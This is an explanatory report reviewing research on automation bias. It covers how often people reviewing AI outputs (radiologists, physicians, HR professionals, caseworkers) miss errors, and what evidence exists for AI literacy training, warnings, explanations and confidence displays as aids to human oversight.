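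*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automatic readings of heart traces. When the machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the heart rhythm or prevent clots.

These numbers should not be averaged, because the 26% is a relative increase, the quarter is a rate of acceptance, and the radiology figures measure correct answers. Together they show that people who review an output often miss errors, and that the share they miss varies greatly with the task. An office therefore cannot apply a failure rate from the literature to its own caseworkers.

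### Difficult checks and heavy workloads

Part of the variation may come from how hard it is to check an output. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that automation bias also occurs in single tasks, typically in diagnosis, where confirming an answer was difficult. They therefore questioned the prevailing view that the bias occurs only when people do several things at once. Three of the four studies behind the 26% figure also gave participants only one task.

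A caseworker in the benefits office can easily compare one monthly salary with one payslip. If the claimant has worked irregular hours for three employers, the caseworker may need an hour to reconstruct a year's income and must keep many figures in mind. Lyell and Coiera link automation bias to this mental effort and suggest that reducing that effort may help. If they are right, the office has a reason to give caseworkers a clear table of earnings as well as a warning about overreliance.

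The evidence that heavier workloads increase automation bias is uneven. Lyell and Coiera describe the research as fragmented, and few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, neither task complexity nor interruptions affected the bias. The simulated tasks may not have differed enough in difficulty, or the alerts may have been persuasive regardless of workload. Goddard and colleagues, who had less research to draw on, listed workload, task complexity and time pressure as influences on automation bias. Overloaded caseworkers will probably check less, but the office should not expect hiring more of them to eliminate the problem.

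### When professionals rejected the advice

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, seems to contradict much of this. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human overseers would correct an AI system that discriminated.

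The researchers first had 528 members of the public, the job and loan applicants, add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well applicants would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

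Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with recommendations from one of the models. The screen showed how the AI had graded each characteristic. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals mostly disregarded the AI's advice. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but those who had its advice earned no more than those who had none. EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Joint Research Centre, also wrote about the experiment that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

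Yet the advice changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI, the disadvantage for men disappeared. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and against Italian applicants. A recommendation can therefore have little effect on any one choice and still produce discrimination across hundreds, because it pushes them all in the same direction. A caseworker who often disagrees with the benefits system could likewise pass on its bias against a group of claimants.

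To correct the discrimination, the professionals would have had to reject the generic AI's advice more often than the fair AI's. They followed both equally often, even though the researchers had told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This weakens the case that an awareness notice would satisfy Article 14, though the notice in the experiment was about discrimination and did not mention automation bias.

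Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Calling it algorithm aversion goes slightly too far, because nobody in the experiment received advice from a human expert. The professionals might have ignored a colleague just as readily, which would not be algorithm aversion. "Under-reliance" is a safer description, at least for predicting performance. On fairness, the problem was that the professionals followed the discriminatory advice often enough to change the outcome.

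The experiment is also a weak guide to a real bank because the applicants appeared as a few lines in a table, the payments were only a few euros, and most participants profited from following the discriminatory model. But the incentive to follow the model may be realistic. In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this is a problem of intentions, and knowing that the AI discriminates would not solve it.

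### Agreeing when the advice fits

People may also follow a machine selectively, when it supports what they already believe. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments in the Netherlands in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for this tendency and for automation bias. Participants had to choose between teachers after seeing a numeric prediction for each. Some believed an algorithm had made the predictions, and others believed a human expert had. In some versions, the teacher with the lowest prediction had a traditionally Moroccan name.

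In all three experiments, participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The participants in the third experiment, who were civil servants, were less likely to follow the algorithm, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

The second experiment did find a stereotype effect. Participants followed a low prediction more readily when it concerned the teacher with the Moroccan name, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The effect did not recur among the civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had surveyed them soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the officials had become more alert to such bias. The experiments therefore provide evidence of selective agreement among members of the public, but not among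 officials in general.

People who trust a faulty algorithm and a faulty expert equally have no special weakness for machines, but they may still rely too much on both, so automation bias remains possible. The claimant with the old tax record suffers the same harm in either case. Comparing how people respond to an algorithm and to a human adviser helps explain why they defer, while comparing how they respond to right and wrong advice shows whether they catch errors.

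Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals' own preferences influenced which applicants they chose, which is similar to selective agreement. The researchers had worried that biased professionals might use even fair recommendations to discriminate more precisely, but personal preferences influenced their choices no more with AI than without it.

Participants in another hiring experiment agreed much more closely with the machine. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article on the human resources trade site HCAMag, describes how University of Washington researchers asked participants to pick three of five candidates for interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and their names and memberships signalled their race. Participants first chose without AI and then with simulated suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, and their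 choices tended to mirror the bias. Perhaps they agreed more than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment because they had no reason to prefer one equally qualified candidate over another, so a recommendation could settle the choice.

### When people rely too much, and when too little

No single experiment has varied all the relevant conditions, so any explanation of these differences is partly guesswork. Overreliance seems more likely when the system has recently been right many times, the answer is hard to check and the user lacks the experience to recognise a mistake. All three conditions applied to the inexperienced radiologists, and they would largely apply to a newly hired caseworker who reviews complicated income records with a well-regarded system.

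People seem more likely to reject advice when they think they can judge the case themselves. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were willing to let AI analyse data, less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it assess personal qualities. They accepted its support more readily for trivial decisions. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right, so they had little basis for learning that following its advice would have earned them more money. The radiologists, by contrast, began with ten correct suggestions.

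A public scandal may push people in the same direction, as may have happened to the Dutch civil servants. So staff in one office may begin by distrusting a new system, come to accept almost everything it recommends, and then reject good recommendations after a widely reported failure. A course that only warned against automation bias would suit the middle period but might worsen the distrust in the other two.

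### What fluent language models change

Most of these experiments used alerts, scores or ratings. A language model writes whole paragraphs, and its mistakes can be as well written as its correct statements. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, because it can express more confidence than the output deserves. But none of the studies it identified tested this directly. *Black Box Warning* also argues that users easily overlook confabulations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but it reports no experiment of its own.

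There is better evidence that automation bias persists with language models than that their fluency causes it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when an advanced language model gave them wrong answers. To show that fluency was responsible, researchers would have to give some physicians a wrong diagnosis in confident prose and others the same diagnosis as a bare label, then compare how often each group accepted it.

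Language models would probably make checking harder even if fluent wording has no effect. The older benefits software gives the caseworker one recommendation and one income figure to verify. A language model might summarise a 40-page file in 20 sentences, any of which could be wrong. It might also leave out the letter in which the claimant reports losing a job. Nothing in the summary would reveal the omission, so the caseworker could find it only by reading the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

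## Does AI literacy training make people better overseers?

A caseworker who has to check a fluent summary against a 40-page file needs some preparation, and the usual answer is training. Organisations use that word for at least four activities, and the evidence for each is different. In the benefits office, training could mean:

- general knowledge of AI, such as a course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and why they state false things;
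- a warning about automation bias, with an instruction to check the system's recommendations;
- knowledge of how one particular system fails, such as the benefits software's trouble with irregular incomes;
- practice on failures with feedback, in which caseworkers review files that contain known mistakes and then learn which ones they missed.

One course can contain all four, and the AI Act's literacy duty largely lets employers choose which to include. A general course is probably the cheapest, because the same slides suit every office and every system. Practice costs more, because someone has to build the faulty files and keep them up to date.

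### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how people who have taken a general AI literacy course respond to wrong AI advice. The participants were 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically.

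Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received then graded the diagnoses, the evidence offered for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

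Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The groups differed even more in how often their first choice of diagnosis was right (90.5% against 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points).

The effect on the altered cases may have been larger, because the average also includes three cases in which both groups saw good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, a 14-point gap over all six cases would mean a 28-point gap on the three with errors.

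Wrong advice still misled these doctors after a fairly long course. The trial cannot show whether the course helped at all, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors who saw the same errors might also have scored 73%, which would mean the training made no difference, or they might have scored 61%, which would mean it halved the harm from the wrong advice.

They would also have needed a group that worked without AI because, as in the experiment with radiologists, the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Suppose physicians score 85% on the three altered cases with good advice and 57% with bad advice. If they would score 60% alone, the bad advice lowers their score by three points, and the other 25 points of the gap come from the lack of good advice. If they would score 80% alone, the bad advice lowers their score by 23 points. Qazi and colleagues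 conclude that the errors degraded performance "by inducing automation bias", but their design cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

### Trained doctors with and without a language model

A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include a group without AI. The researchers trained 60 physicians in Pakistan to use AI and randomly gave some of them a language model in addition to conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

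Access to a language model gave these doctors a large gain of 27.5 points. The researchers conclude that this shows a critical need for AI education, but again everyone in the study had been trained, so the gain measures only the effect of having the model. Untrained doctors might have gained just as much.

An earlier American trial seems to suggest otherwise. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, reports that 50 physicians worked on similar cases with or without a language model, and scored almost the same with it (76%) as without it (74%). *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work as a sign that the benefits may be larger when doctors also get AI literacy training. That may be right, but comparing the Pakistani and American results is a poor way to show it, because the American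 doctors scored 74% without AI and had much less room to improve than the Pakistani doctors who scored 42.6%.

The companion trial also provides evidence of under-reliance. The language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians using it. The physicians must have prompted it in ways that produced worse answers, or rejected or overlooked some good ones. A course that taught both prompting and critical evaluation therefore still left room to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

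Scores in Qazi and colleagues' trial and the companion trial are evidently not comparable. Physicians with ordinary, unaltered access in the companion trial scored 71.4%, slightly less than those who received deliberately flawed advice in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The 42.6% therefore can't serve as the missing baseline for Qazi and colleagues' trial or show that even flawed advice was much better than none.

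Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, studied people with much less training. They gave 185 second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, then consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than the rest did. They could tell that the chatbot had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made their answers more accurate.

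As in the trials with physicians, all the students had received the instruction, so we can't tell from the exercise what effect the lecture had. The weakest students improved most with the chatbot, but some of them would probably have improved on a second attempt without it.

### Knowing more and feeling more certain

General courses usually end with a test or a questionnaire. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who role-played the training of a language model then scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale (55.22 against 51.44). The largest gain was in data literacy. The groups did not differ significantly in recognising AI persuasion or its influence, or in detecting AI. An office that looked only at the total score would conclude that the course had worked, even if it wanted staff who notice when an AI is influencing them.

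A questionnaire can also miss a real improvement. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a workshop that improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Their ratings of their own knowledge and habits hardly changed and did not predict their behaviour or performance. The study is some of the better evidence that teaching people about AI can change what they do, although managing a chatbot during a school task is fairly different from overseeing decisions about other people.

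Some research has linked knowledge of AI to misplaced confidence. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test using ChatGPT-4o. The participants got about three more right than a comparison population that worked without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by four. Those with more technical knowledge of AI, as measured by a 31-item AI literacy questionnaire, were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. A second study of 452 people, who were offered payment for accurate self-assessment, produced the same pattern.

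The study does not prove that courses make people overconfident, because nobody in it received AI training. People who rate their AI skills highly may also rate everything else about themselves highly, and overestimating a total score is different from accepting a particular wrong answer. Still, a caseworker who feels sure she would notice a mistake has less reason to open the payslips, and a certificate in AI literacy might make her feel more sure.

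In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured reliance itself. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants saw ten harder pictures for seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

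Horowitz and Kahn expected, and found, that reliance on AI rises and then falls as a person's background in AI increases. They measured background with an index that combined familiarity, experience and knowledge. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain the peak as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

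A short introductory course might therefore move complete beginners to the point where they trust AI most. The study gives some reason to worry about this but doesn't establish it. Horowitz and Kahn measured the background that people already had, and people who can program differ from those who can't in many other ways. Few participants scored near the top of the index; the average was 0.23 and the highest value was 0.86. The researchers also counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the participants with the most background may have spotted more bad recommendations or simply ignored more good ones.

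### Telling people about automation bias

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reports a 1990s experiment that tested something very close to this, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

The researchers had 144 students use a simple flight simulator, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges. An automated aid prompted them to respond to events on the map or gauges, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. All students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could catch every error by looking at another part of the same screen.

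The groups differed in what the researchers had told them beforehand.

| Instruction before the session | Commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.31 |
| People over-rely on such aids and make two kinds of error; here is how to avoid them, and you must check | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of automation bias made a statistically significant difference, cutting commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. Neither the order to check by itself nor the word "Verify" next to each instruction on the screen reliably helped. None of these measures reduced omission errors, and the students made an average of 1.85 out of a possible six.

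This is better evidence for warnings than critics of awareness training might expect. It also fits the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias, because students who had been taught about this bias still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. They were tested shortly after hearing the explanation, whereas an overseer may review claims for almost a year after taking a course. Skitka and colleagues counted missed and wrong responses but did not examine whether the warned students also rejected more of the aid's correct instructions.

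The lack of effect on omission errors makes sense. A wrong instruction gives people something to check, but when the aid gives no alert, they have to remember to keep checking the gauges without a prompt.

An earlier experiment in Skitka's report suggests that people can know a system is unreliable and still depend on it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Yet the students with the aid underestimated it, guessing afterwards that it had announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Teaching them its true accuracy would have given them reason to trust it more.

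Adding a second person did not help either. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone, although both partners were responsible for watching the displays. The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. In a parallel study of professional pilots, published in 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that automation bias persisted in trained crews too. But that study had no pilots working alone for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a second pilot made a difference.

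These studies are more than 20 years old, and the aid in them gave brief instructions that students could check at a glance. The trials with physicians and language models did not repeat the comparison of people who had heard about automation bias with people who had not.

### Can people learn to resist biases in general?

Researchers have done more studies of lessons about other biases, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. They could combine 41 of the studies to estimate how much the teaching reduced the likelihood of committing a bias, and found an average effect of g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

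The effect size g is the difference between the average scores of the trained and untrained groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 puts the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained students (50% would mean no effect), and a randomly chosen trained student would outscore a randomly chosen untrained one about 57 times in 100. A g of 0.26 does not mean that training removed 26% of errors.

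That is a small improvement, and the true effect could be smaller. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every study as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in the research that could distort its results. They also saw some risk that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. Some cognitive biases were hard to reduce, including the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how typical it looks.

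For an employer, the main limitation is that the trials took place in educational settings, and it remains open whether the gains carry over to real decisions. A caseworker with 30 claims to finish has to recognise for herself when to slow down, without the hint a student gets when an exercise follows a lesson on confirmation bias.

Studies in medicine partly test that step, with mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals learned about cognitive errors and how to counter them. They then made fewer diagnostic errors, but the test used written cases designed to provoke those errors. In another study, teaching medical students to switch deliberately to analytic reasoning in risky situations did not reduce their errors. After a third programme, emergency medicine residents reported knowing more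 about such strategies, which is much weaker evidence than a measured drop in errors.

### Knowing how one system fails

A caseworker who knows that the benefits system uses old tax records can decide which of 1,000 claims to check for ten minutes and which to check for one. General advice to be careful doesn't help with that choice, because it applies equally to every claim.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes that AI literacy efforts include plain reports of how a given model is likely to behave. Published test scores are little use to most people, because they cannot tell what 85% on a technical benchmark means for their own task. A course could also correct specific misconceptions. For example, many users do not realise that a language model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer.

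These proposals are sensible but untested. In their survey, Horowitz and Kahn told some participants that the AI had been extensively tested and trained for the task, and others that it was still being tested and trained. The first group was only about two percentage points more likely to change their answer. A vague statement about quality seems to have little influence. A statement that the system fails on a recognisable type of case might have more, because people can act on it, but the survey did not test that.

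Knowing a system's weak points also depends on knowing the subject. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions, some with AI suggestions and some without. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors were wrong in 66% of cases and members of the public in 75.5%. The tutors' expertise helped somewhat, as experience helped the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study. But participants who saw wrong suggestions did worse than those who saw none, so expertise did not ensure that tutors caught the error. Teaching a new caseworker the rules on irregular income could well improve her oversight more than another lesson on language models, although none of these studies compared the two.

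### Practising on a system that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), compared a warning with experience. They taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and later excluded one for not following the instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair.

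In the first session, the students learned to find and manage faults by hand. In the second, they practised with the aid. The researchers told all of them beforehand that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly during practice for half of the students and missed two of ten faults for the other half. The second group recorded every fault they noticed and got feedback after each 20-minute unit, so they knew what they and the aid had missed.

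The test that followed lasted 100 minutes. The aid worked correctly for the first nine faults but missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard that the aid could fail, 80% missed that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. The second group had also checked the system more often while everything seemed normal.

The 18% amounts to only two students, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the comparison is unusually clear, because both groups received the same warning and only one had the experience. It is the most direct evidence here that practice can add something a warning alone can't provide.

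When the aid missed another fault a little later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% missed it). The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in practice. In a benefits office, however, such a failure would harm a claimant. Practice lets people experience the aid's failures before anyone is harmed, and feedback ensures that they notice them.

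The improvement did not extend to a different kind of failure. For the last fault in the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of all students carried out the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. Having seen the aid miss faults, the trained students watched for missed faults but did not doubt its diagnoses any more than the other students did. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, students instead practised with wrong diagnoses. They then checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor more closely when the aid reported no problem.

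Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function a system has. Training for software that both recommends decisions and summarises files would therefore include wrong recommendations and summaries that contain false statements or leave out facts.

More checking would not prevent every error. About a fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair had looked at all the information they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. They needed help weighing the evidence, which may call for a different exercise. A trainer could show a caseworker a payslip that contradicts the recommendation and ask her which she believes and why.

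The students took the test on the same day as the practice, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts. It also doesn't show whether practice works with language models, whose failures take many more forms than a missed alarm. Someone who has learned to spot an invented income figure may not notice that a summary doesn't mention a letter.

### What a training programme would have to contain

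On this evidence, the benefits office should spend most of its training time on practice with faulty files, and much less on lectures. A short introduction to AI would teach staff the vocabulary. Explaining automation bias also seems worthwhile, since it takes a few minutes and reduced commission errors in Skitka's experiment. A three-day general course would be harder to justify if it left no time for practice.

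New caseworkers would first learn to assess claims without seeing the system's recommendation, because they need some idea of the right answer to notice when a recommendation is wrong. Bainbridge's objection to classroom teaching applies to teaching benefit rules as much as to training control-room operators. Caseworkers would then learn where the system goes wrong, using the provider's instructions and patterns in successful appeals. Somebody has to revise this material when the provider updates the software.

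The practice files would need examples of every important type of failure, including omissions, and some of the errors should be as hard to spot as real ones. Most of the files should contain correct recommendations. If every recommendation were wrong, caseworkers could get full marks by overturning everything, and they would carry that habit into their real work. Feedback therefore has to cover both the errors they missed and the correct recommendations they rejected.

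Since the experiments on failures and warnings tested people within hours, the office would have to find out how often to repeat the exercise. It could give staff a few new files after three months and again after six. It could also train half of its caseworkers a few weeks before the others, which the trials with physicians did not do. If both halves review the same files before the second half is trained, the difference between their results is a reasonable estimate of the training's effect.

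None of the studies tested this combination, and most of the evidence for its central part comes from testing a few dozen students in a simulator before language models existed. Training may also work better alongside changes to the screen, such as the behavioural nudge that *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested in 72 physicians who had already received AI training.

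## Which design features help people catch errors, and at what cost?

A caseworker may have forgotten her training by the time she meets a difficult claim, but a design feature is on the screen when she decides. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites research on medical diagnosis in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias did. But people can ignore a feature, and it can be wrong about the case. It may also slow down every decision or lead people to reject good recommendations.

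### Explanations

An explanation gives the reasons for an output. The benefits software might show that it recommends rejection because the claimant's recorded income is over the limit. Ideally, the caseworker would then notice that the income figure is a year old and overturn the recommendation.

Most experiments have found that people don't use explanations this way. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, published between 2015 and April 2025. They concluded that explanations may make users more willing to accept a system but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. In one of the studies, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heat maps that highlighted areas of a mammogram. The heat maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended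 to encourage overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the others. But the overall differences between the groups were not significant.

Making explanations more or less detailed doesn't reliably help either. Romeo and Conti describe a hiring experiment in which complex explanations increased people's mental load, and a study of 220 psychiatrists in which the simplest explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. In a study of chemotherapy prescriptions, varying the explanation among four types did not make people significantly better at recognising wrong recommendations. Romeo and Conti don't pool the results of these studies, so their review gives no average effect size.

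Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the poor results arise because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In an earlier study of reading comprehension, for instance, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question unaided. Such an explanation saves little work, so people often skip it and accept the AI's answer.

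The researchers tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the route.

In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted route made no difference in small and medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, which took the most effort to solve unaided. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in medium mazes too. In further studies, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when a correct answer earned more money. Even with a good explanation, a caseworker whose manager counts only closed files has little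 to gain from checking.

A useful explanation from the benefits software might show the tax record and the latest payslip side by side, with their dates, so that the caseworker could see in seconds that the two disagree. A fluent paragraph about the claimant's finances would help her much less, because she would have to open the file to check it.

Explanations were more likely to expose errors in the maze experiment than they would be in most offices. The researchers ensured that every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong route, which was easy to spot because the line crossed a wall. A language model can give plausible reasons for a wrong recommendation, and if its summary leaves out the letter about a lost job, its explanation probably will too.

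### Confidence scores

A confidence score should help the caseworker decide where to spend her time. Suppose the benefits software marks 100 of the month's 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, and these include 30 of the 50 wrong ones. If she checks a marked recommendation, she has a 30% chance of finding an error, compared with about 2% for an unmarked one. The marks save her much fruitless checking, but they also give her less reason to examine the other 900 recommendations, which contain the remaining 20 errors.

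There is little evidence that confidence scores alone change behaviour in this way. Buçinca and colleagues tested a design that showed an explanation and, whenever the AI was uncertain, its confidence as a percentage. Participants did not do significantly better with the percentage than with the explanation alone, but only about 44 people used each design, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Romeo and Conti mention several researchers who recommend showing uncertainty, but they also report an experiment with 160 students in which feedback meant to match people's trust to the system's reliability did not help.

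A trial listed by the University of California, San Francisco, is designed to test uncertainty displays on about 100 participants who diagnose written cases. According to the trial listing on Tundra Space, the AI's estimate appears with a band showing its uncertainty, and the researchers make the band 1.5 times as wide when the advice is misleading. The trial can show whether people respond to a good signal, but not whether a real system would produce one, because a real system can be wrong and still display a narrow band.

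### The 2026 traffic-light trial

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a signal based on a real assessment of each recommendation. The researchers randomly divided 72 physicians who had AI training into two groups and gave them six written cases, with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations they could choose to consult. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, as in the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues.

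One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test sets, plus a percentage and a coloured light for each recommendation. The reminder was meant to give physicians realistic expectations, and the light was meant to draw their attention to doubtful cases.

The registration of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* explains how the light worked. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. One of the three raters was therefore the model that had produced the recommendation.

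If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 90%, 85% and 50% would average 75% and turn the light red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 45% would average about 82% and turn it orange, even though one model gave a very low rating. A design that also displayed the lowest rating would show that disagreement.

According to the registration, physicians had about 75 minutes, worked under supervision, and could use conventional reference sources. They all saw the same prepared text for each case instead of chatting with the model, so differences in prompting skill could not affect the result.

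Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the reminder and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because all the physicians had AI training and the additions still helped. But the interval is wide, so the true gain could be too small to justify the expense of running three models for every recommendation.

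The gain also doesn't measure the share of errors that physicians caught. Syfrah (2026), a site that republishes trial registrations, lists how the reviewers would award points: one for each plausible diagnosis and each correct finding for or against it, 18 for the most accurate final diagnosis, and up to one for each suggested next step. A higher average over the six cases could mean that physicians rejected more of the wrong recommendations or that they made better use of the right ones. A separate count for the three flawed cases would be more useful to an office that wants to know how many errors its staff would catch.

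*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a preprint posted in June 2026 without peer review. The researchers originally planned for 50 participants but recruited more. This is often harmless, but a reviewer would probably ask when and why the number changed, because adding people after looking at the results would make a chance finding more likely.

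The trial tested the reminder and the light only together. The reminder alone might have produced the whole gain, in which case the three rating models were unnecessary, or it might have done nothing. To separate the effects, researchers would need two more groups, one with only the reminder and one with only the light.

The larger problem is that the light depends on the rating models detecting the error. In the trial, the researchers had written the errors into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. In a hospital, it would be rating its own mistakes, and whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis might also make it confident in that diagnosis. The other two models might share the error if they were trained on similar material. The physician would then see an orange or green light next to a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than seeing no light.

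### Warnings

With a general warning, the overseer learns that the system can be wrong but not which output is doubtful. The idea is that people who expect mistakes will look for them.

Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with an AI dashboard. Those who had learned about possible errors in the system checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and thorough checking improved accuracy. Emphasising people's responsibility for the decision had no significant effect on how much they checked. This casts doubt on AESIA's interpretation of the automation bias clause, which relies on users knowing they have final responsibility.

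Other studies found less benefit from warnings. In the mammogram study with heat maps, giving radiologists negative information about AI beforehand made no significant difference. The word "Verify" beside each instruction did not reliably help Skitka's students either. Kupfer and colleagues' participants may have benefited because the dashboard gave them something specific to check, such as separate scores for education and skills. A banner that says "AI can make mistakes" doesn't give a caseworker anything specific to check.

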